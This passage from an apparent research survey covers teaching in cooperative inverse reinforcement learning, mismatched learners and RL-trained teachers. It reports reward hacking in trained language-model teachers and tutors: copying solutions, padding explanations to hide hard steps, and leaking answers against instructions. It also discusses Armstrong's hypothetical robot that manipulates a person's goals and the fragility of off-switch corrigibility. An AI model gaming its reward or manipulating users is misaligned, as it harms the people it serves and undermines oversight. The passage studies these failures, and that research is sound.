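
They call a game *action-separable* if every goal has signals that are the human teacher's best moves for that goal and no other, and if using these signals never reduces the reward. The paperclip game is not action-separable because teaching can reduce the reward. At θ = 0.49, a fully informed pair would make two staples and then 50 of each item, for a total reward of 51.02, while the teacher's lesson leads to a total of 51.00.

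For action-separable games, Lazarski and Fisac prove that the teaching human and the pragmatic learner are an optimal pair when both are perfectly rational. The learner infers the goal from her move, and because that move doesn't reduce their reward, they earn as much as a fully informed pair would, whichever goal she has. No pair can earn more than that. Both agents receive the same reward, so neither can gain by changing policy alone, and further levels of reasoning are unnecessary.

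Their algorithm finds this pair in a number of steps proportional to |Θ| × |𝒜ᴴ| × |𝒜ᴿ|. With ten goals and five actions per agent, this product is 250, while the coordinator has almost 49 million options at a single step. The count doesn't include working out what each action is worth when the goal is known. The algorithm also checks the conditions, and gives no solution if two goals share a signal or if sending a signal reduces reward.

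The theorem covers every game of this type, but Lazarski and Fisac demonstrate the method only on the two-shape example, over a range of starting beliefs and rationality parameters and without human participants. They leave for later work games in which one move suits several goals, where the learner would need more than one step to find out what the teacher wants.

### Control and correct interpretation

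We can use the block game to test Lazarski and Fisac's reply to Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic learner gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. In *One Step to Alignment* (2026), an undergraduate thesis on the same results, Lazarski calls the resulting robot corrigible by design.

In the block game, the pragmatic learner's belief responds to the person's cues. After she puts a block at the side, it is certain of the low shape, and after she puts one on top, it is certain of the L. But its action is the same in both cases, since the correct reply to either signal is to put its own block at the side. A robot that always put its block there, with no model of people, would do just as well. The person has control because the robot leaves the decision to her, much like the cooking robot that prepared meat and bread whatever she did. At b = 0.2, the literal learner does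 change its action in response to hers, which cancels her choice.

Control helps only a person who knows how to use it. A lone human who wants the L puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic learner then completes the low shape. If the robot's starting belief of 0.2 is accurate, so that one person in five wants the low shape, the average rewards are:

| Person | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner |
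|---|---|---|
| Building as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching | 1.6 | 2.0 |

These averages, calculated from the payoff table, follow the order in Milli and Dragan's ranking theorem. The pragmatic learner does better overall only if more than half of the people teach. If 1% of people want the low shape, 98% have to teach before the pragmatic learner is the better choice.

The reply is more convincing when the starting belief is wrong. A person who wants the low shape always gets it from the pragmatic learner, even if she has never thought about teaching, but never from a literal learner that starts with b = 0.2. She can correct the pragmatic learner's mistaken belief with a single move, but the learner gives up a correct belief just as easily, after a move that may have meant nothing.

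Other work on assistance games also suggests that control depends on an accurate model. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the off-switch game, in which a person can turn a robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot uncertain about the person's reward will let her turn it off, but Carey and colleagues showed that this result can fail if the robot's model is wrong. *AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper on solving larger assistance games, calls an accurate model of the human essential.

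### A robot that changes what the person wants

In all these games, the teacher influences what the robot believes about her goal, but the goal never changes. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Stuart Armstrong asks what happens if the robot can also influence the teacher.

His example begins in a state where nothing earns a reward and neither agent can affect what happens next, so the robot's first action should make no difference. But one of its options is to manipulate the person, perhaps by tricking her, drugging her or using effective propaganda. If it does, she will from then on act optimally for a different reward parameter, θ′, instead of θ. The robot knows neither parameter, but it knows that its action determines which one she follows.

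As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person wants coffee, which the robot makes well enough to earn a reward of 8. The robot could manipulate her into wanting water, which it can serve perfectly for a reward of 10. If it treats whatever she pursues afterwards as her goal, it will manipulate her to earn the higher reward.

The robot might instead treat her new behaviour as a mistake and continue to serve coffee. But a mistake and a real preference can look the same, so the robot would need a further assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this problem in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. Armstrong notes that the robot can't simply rely on recognising manipulation, because a robot that could identify all its manipulative actions would not have had the problem in the first place.

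A designer could instead give her a single compound reward, which values coffee if the robot has left her alone and water if it has manipulated her. CIRL rewards normally depend only on the current state and actions, so the designer would have to let them depend on the whole history. The compound reward then fits her behaviour perfectly. Formally, the robot is only learning a fixed fact about her, but in practice it still chooses whether she will want coffee or water.

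Her behaviour also doesn't determine the relative scale of the two parts of that reward. Halving every value in the water part doesn't change how she acts, but manipulation then earns 5 instead of 10, so the robot makes coffee. The robot's decision therefore depends on the scale the designer happened to build into its starting belief. Armstrong considers choosing scales that favour neither part, or preferring simpler reward functions, but isn't confident that either would work. Preferring simplicity may not help, because a person might be much simpler to describe after the robot has injected her with heroin.

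One commenter replied that the CIRL model may be unable to represent manipulation. Both agents see the whole state of the world, so that state can't contain the private part of a person's mind, and no action in the game can change θ. The formal game does work this way, so the optimality results for meals and blocks don't rule out manipulation by a real robot that can influence its user.

Within the formal game, learning is unbiased in Armstrong's sense. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* calls a learning process unbiased if the agent's policy can't change the probability it expects to end up giving each reward function. On the lawn, for example, a literal learner watching a literal walker ends up giving "allowed" a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 the rest of the time, which averages to its starting belief of 1/2. A learner with a correct model of a fixed θ can't expect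 to move its belief in a direction it prefers.

Armstrong (2016) raised an earlier version of the objection in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. A commenter quoted under the heading *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* answered that one would have to stretch to write an implementation that behaved this way, and that it would look rather silly. The danger does require an odd combination, in which the robot foresees that its action will change her behaviour but still judges the action by the changed behaviour. If it judged the action by what she wanted beforehand, it would have no reason to manipulate her, but it would still have to know which of its actions change her. Otherwise it might influence her by accident and then take her new taste for water as a demonstration of what she had wanted all along.

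## Mismatched learners: teaching without knowing what the learner sees, wants or will face

Every teaching bonus depends on a prediction of how the learner will respond. A teacher can misjudge how rational the learner thinks she is, or whether it expects to be taught. She can also be wrong about what the learner sees, what it is willing to do, what it already knows and where it will use the lesson.

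### A learner that sees one cell in five

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that describes the world with different features from its teacher's. A state with features φ(s) is worth φ(s)·θ, where θ has length 1, but the learner sees only Aφ(s). The matrix A, which they call the learner's worldview, may drop some features or mix them together. The learner looks for a policy that matches the teacher's feature counts, as far as it can see them.

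In their example, five cells in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling. An agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. An expert heads for the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that sees only whether it is in the central cell can't distinguish this policy from its mirror image, which earns −0.75. The averages and risk values for this example are calculated from the cell values.

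A teacher who walks to the centre and then alternates between the cells worth 0 and 0.5 earns only 0.25 per step. Her policy has a mirror image too, but a learner that picks it earns −0.25 instead of −0.75. Haug and colleagues conclude that her demonstration is better in the worst case. It is no better on average, since a learner that picks between the two matching policies with equal probability averages zero after either demonstration.

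Their measure of the problem is the *teaching risk*:

$$\rho(A;\theta)=\max_{Av=0,\;\lVert v\rVert\le 1} v\cdot\theta.$$

Each v is a change in feature counts that the learner can't see, and ρ is the most that such a change of length at most 1 can add to the true reward. ρ is 0 if the learner can see everything that matters and 1 if it can see nothing that matters. In the row of cells, ρ is 1 because the only cell the learner recognises is worth nothing. ρ would be 0.77 if the learner could also recognise the right-hand cell, and 0.45 if it could also recognise both end cells.

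Suppose the learner's counts, as it sees them, are within ε of the teacher's. Haug and colleagues prove that the difference between their true rewards is then less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho(A;\theta)\,D.$$

Here D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference that the learner can see. Better imitation reduces the first term but not the second. In the experiments, the bound was usually far too pessimistic, and learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high. A limited view did less harm when discounting was low, because a learner that could recognise only a distant source of reward still had time to reach it.

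Haug and colleagues' remedy is to teach features as well as behaviour. This could mean adding a sensor to a car, or pointing out something a person has been ignoring. Each new feature adds a row to A. A teacher who could add any row could simply add θ, which would tell the learner the reward, so the teacher must choose from a fixed list. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that reduces ρ the most, and the learner trains again. On small maps with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles, the teacher usually started with a feature for one of those cells or obstacles.

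This method clearly outperformed adding features at random. A teacher did slightly better by simulating the learner's training with each available feature and adding the best one, but this took much longer and required her to know the learner's algorithm. Computing ρ requires knowing only the reward and what the learner can't see.

The teacher in this study doesn't count the reward from her own demonstration, so the conclusions below about a teacher who does are inferences. Raising the teaching weight can't make a hidden feature visible. The distance penalty from the map would make the teacher give up reward to match counts that the learner never sees, so the penalty should compare Aφ instead of φ. The teacher may lose less by buying a sensor than by changing the demonstration. Once the learner recognises the right-hand cell, only the expert's policy matches an expert demonstration, so the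 teacher can teach without giving up any reward.

### A learner that keeps away from the star

A learner may also see everything and refuse to copy it, as a vegetarian might after watching someone roast a chicken. *Learner-aware Teaching*, by Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, studies learners with preferences of their own, so its setting is no longer an assistance game.

In their example, an agent collects stars worth 1.0 and pluses worth 0.9 on a grid. Each object reappears as soon as the agent collects it, so an expert goes to the nearest star and stays there. The learner, however, wants to avoid certain green cells, which lie near the stars. It matches the teacher's counts of stars and pluses as closely as that preference allows.

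Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert collects ten stars, and the learner is willing to collect at most one star but any number of pluses, up to ten objects in all. The learner copies the expert's counts as closely as it can, so it collects one star and no pluses, for a reward of 1. If the teacher instead collects one star and nine pluses, the learner can copy her exactly and earn 9.1. The expert demonstration fails because this learner copies counts. A learner that knew what both objects were worth and planned for itself would collect the pluses without a special lesson.

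Tschiatschek and colleagues compared a teacher who ignores the learner's preferences with one who knows them and picks the demonstration that leads the learner to the highest reward. Their grids had 100 cells, with yellow cells near the pluses and a third kind of object worth 0.2. The table gives the learner's average reward over ten random grids.

| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores preferences | Teacher allows for them |
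|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green cells and those next to them | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Also cells two steps from green, and yellow cells | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also cells next to yellow | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also cells two steps from yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

If the learner has even one preference that conflicts with the best object, the expert demonstration is almost useless. A teacher who accounts for that preference recovers most of the reward, as long as the learner still has a good alternative.

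If the teacher doesn't know the learner's preferences, she can learn about them from its responses. In a second experiment, the learner had the preference in the second row of the table, but with a firm limit that still allowed some visits to the cells it disliked. The learner earned 7.62 with a teacher who knew the limit and 3.94 with one who ignored it. It earned the least, 1.68, with a cautious teacher, who assumed that it had all the preferences in the table and never showed it rewards that it would have willingly collected.

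Two adaptive teachers came close to the informed one. The first keeps a list of what the learner might be willing to do. When the learner falls short of a demonstration, this teacher rules out everything beyond the learner's response in that direction, then demonstrates the best policy left on the list. Its learner earned 7.50 by the third round, but this fell to 6.85 by the end because the simulated learner computed its responses only approximately. The second teacher starts from what the learner did last and demonstrates something a little more rewarding. Its learner earned 6.14 by the third round and 7.64 by the end.

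Both teachers count only the learner's reward, so the trade-off with the teacher's own reward is again an inference. In the invented example, collecting one star and nine pluses instead of ten stars lowers the teacher's reward by 0.9 and raises the learner's by 8.1. She should give the lesson if a unit of the learner's reward counts at least a ninth as much as a unit of her own.

A teacher can give up more reward finding out what the learner will do than teaching the lesson. The first adaptive method would need two demonstrations here. The learner's response to ten stars shows that it won't collect more than one, so the teacher moves directly to one star and nine pluses. With the second method, her next demonstration might be worth only 4.62, because it has to stay close to a learner that earns 1. A teacher who cares about her own reward would prefer the first method, at least in this example.

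### Driving lessons

A demonstration may also be wasted if the learner already knows what it teaches. Kamalaruban and colleagues tested their two teachers in a driving simulator with several types of road. The learner could already avoid other cars and stones, but it still had to learn to keep off the grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and stay out of the carpool lane. After each demonstration it adjusted its feature weights by one step, much as the robot on the map did.

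The fully informed teacher knows the learner's current weights and how the learner will update them. She picks the demonstration that will bring the weights closest to a target set. The number of demonstrations she needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss of reward, so each time ε is halved, she needs about the same number of extra demonstrations. This guarantee requires that the learner's reward model can represent good driving, and that she can always find a demonstration that moves the weights in nearly the right direction.

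The other teacher has to estimate the learner's behaviour by testing it. Before every fifth demonstration, she has the learner drive each of 40 roads five times. She then demonstrates on the road where her reward and the learner's differ most. Both teachers taught much faster than one who chose roads at random. For the reserved lane, the less informed teacher did better than the fully informed one because she aimed directly at the reward rather than at a set of weights.

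Her rule failed when the learner couldn't learn the lesson. Kamalaruban and colleagues changed the reward so that driving in the reserved lane earned 1, but lost 5 if police were present. A learner that adds up a value for each feature can't represent that combination. Its performance on that road never improved, so the difference in reward stayed large and the teacher kept choosing the same road. Over all the roads, the learner ended up worse than one taught with randomly chosen demonstrations. The problem disappeared when they gave the learner a more flexible reward model. A bonus for each rise in the learner's belief should also avoid the problem if the teacher measures the rises, because she would get nothing for repeating a lesson that has no effect.

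Few students will do 200 test drives for every five lessons. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, the teacher sees only one drive per round. Each round has three steps:

- She asks the learner to drive on the road where a mistake in her estimate of it could matter most. To find that road, she considers 5,000 possible sets of reward weights and judges how well each explains the learner's past drives.
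- She runs IRL on the new drive to update her estimate of the learner's reward function, starting from her previous estimate.
- She gives a demonstration that is likely for an expert but unlikely for the learner as she now understands it.

Standard IRL assumes a fixed policy, but this learner's policy changes with every lesson, so the teacher bases the IRL update on the latest drive alone. When she chooses a road, she also considers earlier drives, giving the latest drive full weight, the previous one 40%, the one before that 16%, and so on.

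The table gives the average number of rounds, over 16 runs, before the learner's loss of reward fell below each level.

| Teacher | Below 2 | Below 1 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| Sees one drive on a road she chooses | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Sees one drive on a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Demonstrates at random, without observing | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Sees one drive but assumes the learner never changes | 31 | 54 | 102 |

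A teacher who sees only one drive per round needs 60% to 70% more rounds than one who knows the learner's policy. Letting the teacher choose the road for that drive helps most at the beginning, and by the strictest standard it saves only three rounds out of 49. A teacher who treats all the drives as evidence about a single, unchanging policy does worse than one who never looks at the learner, so outdated information about a learner can apparently be more harmful than none.

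In both driving studies, every demonstration is good driving and the teacher chooses only which road to show, so she never gives up reward to make a demonstration clearer. If she also cared about task reward, she would have to consider how much of it she loses to demonstrations and tests. This is inference, but the table allows a rough estimate. Suppose a test drive reduces her reward as much as a demonstration does. A teacher who watches one test drive per round then needs 92 drives in total to get the loss below 0.5, compared with 96 for the teacher who demonstrates at random. To get it below 1, she needs 38 compared with 36, so her advantage disappears. If the learner is driving anyway, she loses no reward by watching it, and she needs about half as many demonstrations as the random teacher. On real roads, the tests could reduce reward the most, because a learner that hasn't yet learned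 about pedestrians would be driving among them.

### What to tell a mushroom picker

A teacher can know the learner well and still misjudge where the learner will use the lesson. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) study this in *How to talk so AI will learn*, with a teacher who talks instead of demonstrating. The teacher is a guide who helps a tourist pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values for its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). Each patch offers three of the nine kinds, and the tourist picks one.

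The guide can see only the first patch. She may give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is −2". A literal tourist follows an instruction whenever that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. If the tourist will visit H patches in all, the guide chooses what to say by its average value over the trip:

$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)U_{\text{future}}.$$

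U_present is the tourist's expected reward in the first patch, and U_future is the expected reward in a random later one. H is the guide's *horizon*.

For example, suppose the first patch has a spotted red, a solid red and a solid blue mushroom. The table gives the tourist's expected reward after three things the guide might say. (The figures are worked out from the model and don't come from the paper.)

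| The guide says | First patch | Each later patch | Total, 1 patch | Total, 2 patches | Total, 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 3.37 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.94 | 3.50 |

The instruction is perfect for the first patch, but only a third of later patches contain that kind of mushroom. "Blue is −2" helps in both the first patch and later ones, and is the best of the three for a trip of two patches. "Green is +2" is useless in the first patch, which has nothing green, but is the best for a long trip. Sumers and colleagues found the same progression in their simulations. They also found that instructions become more useful when a patch offers more kinds of mushroom, because a single description is then less likely to identify the best one.

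In a test of the model, 99 people each advised 28 tourists who had one, two or four patches to visit. They mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more. They never learned how the tourists did, so they relied on their own idea of what would help.

Sumers and colleagues then gave all 2,772 messages to simulated learners. A pragmatic learner has to consider the guide's horizon when interpreting a message. An instruction from a guide with a short horizon reveals only what is best in the first patch, while a description from a guide with a long horizon probably names something that matters everywhere. One learner knew the horizon, two assumed a fixed one, and another inferred it from the message, taking an instruction to indicate a short horizon and a description a long one. Afterwards each learner also picked 25 mushrooms by trial and error, starting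 from what it had learned from the message.

| Learner | Reward in an average patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes 1 patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes 4 patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |

A learner that always chose the best mushroom would average 1.75 per patch. Inferring the horizon worked clearly better than assuming that the guide thinks only of the first patch, but only 0.03 better than assuming that the guide thinks of four. The learner that inferred the horizon also did slightly better than the one that knew it, though not when measured by regret. Since the experiment fixed the guides' horizons, Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't follow the model exactly.

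Pragmatic inference helped only with instructions. On those, the learner that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more per patch than the literal learner, because it could work out why the guide had preferred one mushroom to the others. On descriptions it earned 0.07 less, because it didn't fully trust the numbers it heard. It assumed that the guide cared only about what the tourist picked and would say "spotted is +2" when the truth was +1 if that led the tourist to a better choice, but the people in the experiment almost always told the truth.

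The guide gives up no reward by talking in this study, so the study doesn't test a trade-off between teaching and her own reward. But the formula does balance present against future reward. Multiplying it by H gives U_present + (H − 1)U_future, which has the form of a task reward plus a teaching bonus with a weight of H − 1. This weight is the number of later patches, so no designer has to choose it, as in the paperclip game.

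By inference, a guide who also values her own time should give a longer explanation only if the tourist's gain outweighs the extra time she spends. In the example, replacing the instruction with the best description gains the tourist 0.21 if he visits two patches and 1.75 if he visits four. Misjudging how many patches he will visit can do as much harm as a badly chosen weight. If she prepares him for four patches and he visits only one, he gets −0.33 instead of 1.00. If she expects one patch and he visits four, he gets 1.75 instead of 3.50.

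## Robot arms and language-model tutors: teachers trained with a teaching reward

The simulated teachers described so far planned their lessons with a ready-made model of the learner. A teacher can also learn to teach by trial and error, if its training rewards good lessons as well as success at the task. The robot study by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues is an early example. Since 2025, researchers have used similar training for language models that tutor or write explanations. This training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the reward, including behaviour the designer didn't want.

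### Three blocks on a table

A red block and a green block lie close together on a table, and a blue block lies further away. A simulated robot arm has to show that blue should be next to green. If it carries the blue block over to the green one, blue also ends up near red, and an onlooker can't tell which pairing was the goal. If it carries the green block over to the blue one, only those two end up together, so the goal is clear. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call this problem goal ambiguity, meaning the same movement can reach more than one goal.

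In the block-stacking task, a goal is defined by nine yes-or-no facts. Three are about whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six are about whether one block is above another. Only 35 of the 512 combinations are physically possible, including stacks and pyramids. The task reward is the number of pairs of blocks arranged as the goal requires, and it can be 0, 1 or 3. It depends only on the relations that should hold, so the robot loses nothing if the blue block also ends up near the red one. A naive teacher, trained on this reward alone, therefore has no reason to avoid ambiguous movements.

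The teaching robot trains in a loop:

1. It picks a goal from those it has already discovered and tries to reach it.
2. If it succeeds, it infers from its own movements which goal it was pursuing.
3. If the inference is right, it adds a bonus of 1 to its reward.
4. It updates its policy by reinforcement learning and starts again.

It makes the inference by applying Bayes' rule to its movements, as the onlooker in the kitchen did, but uses its own policy instead of the Boltzmann model.

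Suppose, as an invented example, that when the robot wants only the blue and green blocks together, it moves the blue block half the time and the green block the other half. When it wants all three blocks together, it always moves the blue one. After moving blue, it gives "only blue and green" a probability of 1/3, so it guesses "all three" and gets no bonus if its goal was only blue and green. After moving green, it is certain of the goal and gets the bonus. Training therefore makes it move green more often when it wants only blue and green together.

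After training, the teaching robot could infer its own goal from 95.6% of its demonstrations, compared with 83.4% for the naive teacher. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested both on 500 ambiguous situations, each with two goals that a single movement could satisfy. The naive teacher's two demonstrations reached the same goals 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the teaching robot. They drew these situations from a short list they had written by hand, so the 64% and 9% figures apply to difficult cases rather than typical ones.

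### What the learners gained

A second robot then learns from the demonstrations. It uses its own policy to infer the goal of each one, and the teacher tells it whether it is right. It trains on a demonstration only if it inferred the goal correctly, and it also practises by itself.

A literal learner does only this. The learner that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call pragmatic also gives itself a bonus of 1 whenever it can infer its goal from its own successful attempt. This use of "pragmatic" differs from the earlier one, because the learner makes no assumption about whether the teacher is trying to inform it.

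| Teacher | Learner | Infers the goal, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reaches the goal, 100 | Infers the goal, 1,000 | Reaches the goal, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Naive | "Pragmatic" | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Teaching | Literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Teaching | "Pragmatic" | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, which is relatively few but still 3,500 in all, the two bonuses together more than doubled the accuracy of inference. With 1,000 per goal, every learner reached over 90% of the goals, and the advantage in inference shrank to about nine percentage points. With only 10 per goal, no pair mastered all the goals.

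With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learner's bonus helped more than the teacher's. Milli and Dragan's ranking theorem gives the opposite order, with a literal learner and a teacher doing at least as well as a pragmatic learner and a literal human. The theorem doesn't apply here, because this "pragmatic" learner isn't a best response to a teacher. Its bonus trains it to make its behavior for each goal more distinct, which also seems to help it tell other robots' goals apart. Part of the gain probably compounds, since each correct inference gives the learner another demonstration to train on.

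Learners with both bonuses reached 90% of the goals about twice as fast with demonstrations as without. In a simpler task, where an agent draws two coloured balls from a bucket, the teacher-learner pair with both bonuses reached full success twice as fast as the pair with neither.

Ho and colleagues had studied how people teach by demonstration. In 2022, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues took a useful step by studying how such demonstrations affect an artificial learner that trains on them. Their setting is small by later standards, with three blocks, two identical simulated arms and no human teachers or learners.

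### Paying only after success

The robot gets its bonus only if it has reached the goal. Without that condition, it could earn the bonus with a movement that made its intention obvious but left the blocks in the wrong place. A similar problem occurs in Ho and colleagues' showing model, which has no term for the task: the teacher sometimes goes to the wrong goal.

The condition doesn't protect the task completely. Suppose moving the blue block always succeeds and earns 3, with no bonus because the movement is ambiguous. Moving the green block succeeds with probability p and then earns 3 plus a bonus of w, but a failure earns nothing. (These are simplified figures.) The robot prefers to move green if

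$$p\,(3+w) > 3.$$

Its success rate drops from 100% to just over 75% with w = 1, and to about 23% with w = 10, in exchange for clarity.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues say that the size of the bonus made no difference to performance, though they don't report which sizes they tried. This is probably because the clear movement is usually about as easy as the ambiguous one, so any positive bonus is enough to make the teacher choose it, as on the lawn when both routes are equally good. The size might matter more in a task where the clear demonstration is slower or more likely to fail.

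This bonus is also cruder than the belief bonus. The robot gets a bonus of 1 whether its belief in the right goal is 40% or 99%, as long as its guess is correct, so it has little reason to make an adequate demonstration clearer.

### The teacher as its own pupil

Because the teacher tests its demonstrations only on itself, the bonus could encourage signals that only the teacher can interpret. If the arm happened to swing left before one goal and right before another, it would identify both goals from its own habits and earn the bonus, but another robot could not tell the goal from the swing.

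The two robots have the same body, actions, goals, network design and training method. Even so, the best learner inferred the goal of only 84.7% of the teaching robot's demonstrations, while the teacher inferred the goal of 95.6% of them. The teacher's self-test therefore overestimates how clear its demonstrations are to others. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher has no model of the learner's policy and doesn't tailor its demonstrations to a particular learner.

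One of their side experiments suggests that the teaching robot's demonstrations were clearer even to observers unlike the robot itself. They trained a separate neural network to predict goals from demonstrations, without using any robot's policy. With 1,000 training demonstrations per goal, the network identified the goal correctly in 82.0% of the teaching robot's demonstrations and 68.2% of the naive robot's. This is weaker evidence than a test on a new observer, because the network had seen many labelled demonstrations by the same teacher and could have learned its habits. With 100 per goal, the network's accuracy on the teaching robot's demonstrations was only 46.2%, compared with 69.2% for the learner that used its own policy to infer the goal.

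A person watching the arm, or a robot with a different body, would share fewer of the teacher's habits. The teacher and learner would probably differ more in what they find clear, as in other cases where a teacher misjudges its learner.

### Teaching a skill instead of a reward function

The block task is fairly close to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the hidden goal determines which reward the demonstration is meant to earn. But the two robots share no payoff. The teacher finishes training before the learner begins and gains nothing from the learner's success.

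Language-model tutors are further from CIRL. Their students usually need to learn a skill, such as solving mathematics problems, rather than infer a hidden reward function. During the tutor's training, the student is typically a fixed model and only the tutor receives a reward, even when that reward depends on how well the student does.

In CIRL, a teacher who could tell the learner θ should do so, because the learner could then plan for itself. But a tutor who tells a student the answer to one problem has not taught the student to solve the next. The easiest way to measure the tutor's success is to check whether the student now gets this problem right, and a tutor can score perfectly on that measure by giving the answer.

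### Explanations that repeat the solution

Developers often train a small language model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, a process called distillation. Usually, they have trained the stronger model to solve problems, which doesn't necessarily make it good at explaining them. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give the teacher both the question and the solution instead, so that it only has to write an explanation connecting them. Both the teacher and the student that scores it are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The reward is

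$$r = r_{\text{SS}}-\lambda\,r_{\text{KL}},\qquad \lambda=3.$$

The first term, r_SS, is the average log-probability the student assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) of the correct solution after reading the explanation. The second, r_KL, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions for each token of the explanation. For this term, the teacher sees the solution, but the student sees only the question and the explanation so far. The divergence is large when the explanation contains a jump the student wouldn't have expected.

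The second term resembles the penalty on the map, which kept the teacher's path close to what the learner would expect. An invented example shows why it is needed:

| Explanation | r_SS | r_KL | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the solution | −0.05 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −2.75 |
| Works step by step | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

If the explanation already contains the solution, the student can predict it almost perfectly, so copying earns more until λ reaches 0.5. But at a very large λ, the teacher would do best to write what the student would have written anyway, which would teach the student very little.

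Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with λ = 0, and it did learn to repeat the solution. They then trained new students on the explanations from each teacher and averaged their accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science:

| Source of the explanations | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.17% |
| Teacher with λ = 0 | 34.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, with edited explanations | 46.60% |
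| Teacher with the full reward | 49.50% |

Students taught by the teacher with λ = 0 did worse than students with no teacher. This is the clearest case of exploitation in these studies, because the teacher earned its reward as the formula allowed while harming its students.

A second, less damaging exploit was to hide a difficult step by adding easy ones, which lowers the average. If one step has a divergence of 2.0 and nine others have 0.1 each, the average is 0.29, and adding ten steps with no divergence halves it. The full reward therefore also includes a term for the student's least likely solution token and a term for the most surprising token of the explanation, each with a weight of 0.01. When Cetin and colleagues removed these two terms, the explanations became almost twice as long as R1's and full of repetition, but students taught with them still scored 47.43%.

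They chose λ to make the parts of the reward about equal in size at the start of training, and found that small changes to it hardly affected how the reward ranked explanations. To check that the reward was related to learning, they had an early version of the teacher write 16 explanations for every problem, ranked them by reward, and trained 16 students, each on the explanations at one rank. The correlation between rank and the students' performance was over 0.89. That teacher had not yet trained on the reward, so the result doesn't rule out exploits that appear only during training.

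The student that scores the explanations is again a stand-in for the ones that will learn from them. It seems to have been a good stand-in here, since a student with 32 billion parameters scored 73.23% after training on the small teacher's explanations and 71.47% after training on R1's. But that larger student came from the same family of models as the stand-in, so we don't know how well the explanations would suit a very different student, or a person.

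### Tutors that give the answer away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor that holds a conversation. The tutor is another Qwen2.5-7B model and the student is Llama-3.1-8B. They discuss a mathematics problem for up to 16 turns, and then the student writes eight complete solutions with the conversation still in view. The tutor's reward is

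$$r = r_{\text{sol}}+(r_{\text{ped}}-1)\,\lambda.$$

Here r_sol is the share of the eight solutions that are correct. A third language model, the judge, checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its manner was suitable. The teaching score r_ped is 1 if the judge accepts the conversation in every verdict and 0 otherwise, so a rejected conversation lowers the reward by λ.

The table gives the results on 500 new problems. The gain is the rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points. A different judge decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

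| Tutor | Student's gain | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor's instructions prohibited revealing the answer. Before training, it revealed the answer in fewer than a third of conversations. After training with λ = 0, it did so in nine out of ten, because correct solutions were rewarded even when the tutor had supplied them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also saw subtler shortcuts, such as leaving the student only a question like "2+3=?".

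The weight λ determines when telling the student the answer earns more reward than guiding them. Suppose that telling always leads to a correct solution but the judge always rejects the conversation, so the reward is 1 − λ. Suppose also that guidance always passes the judge, so its expected reward is p, the chance that the student then succeeds. Telling earns more if p is below 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, the tutor should give away the answer to any problem on which guidance would succeed less than half the time.

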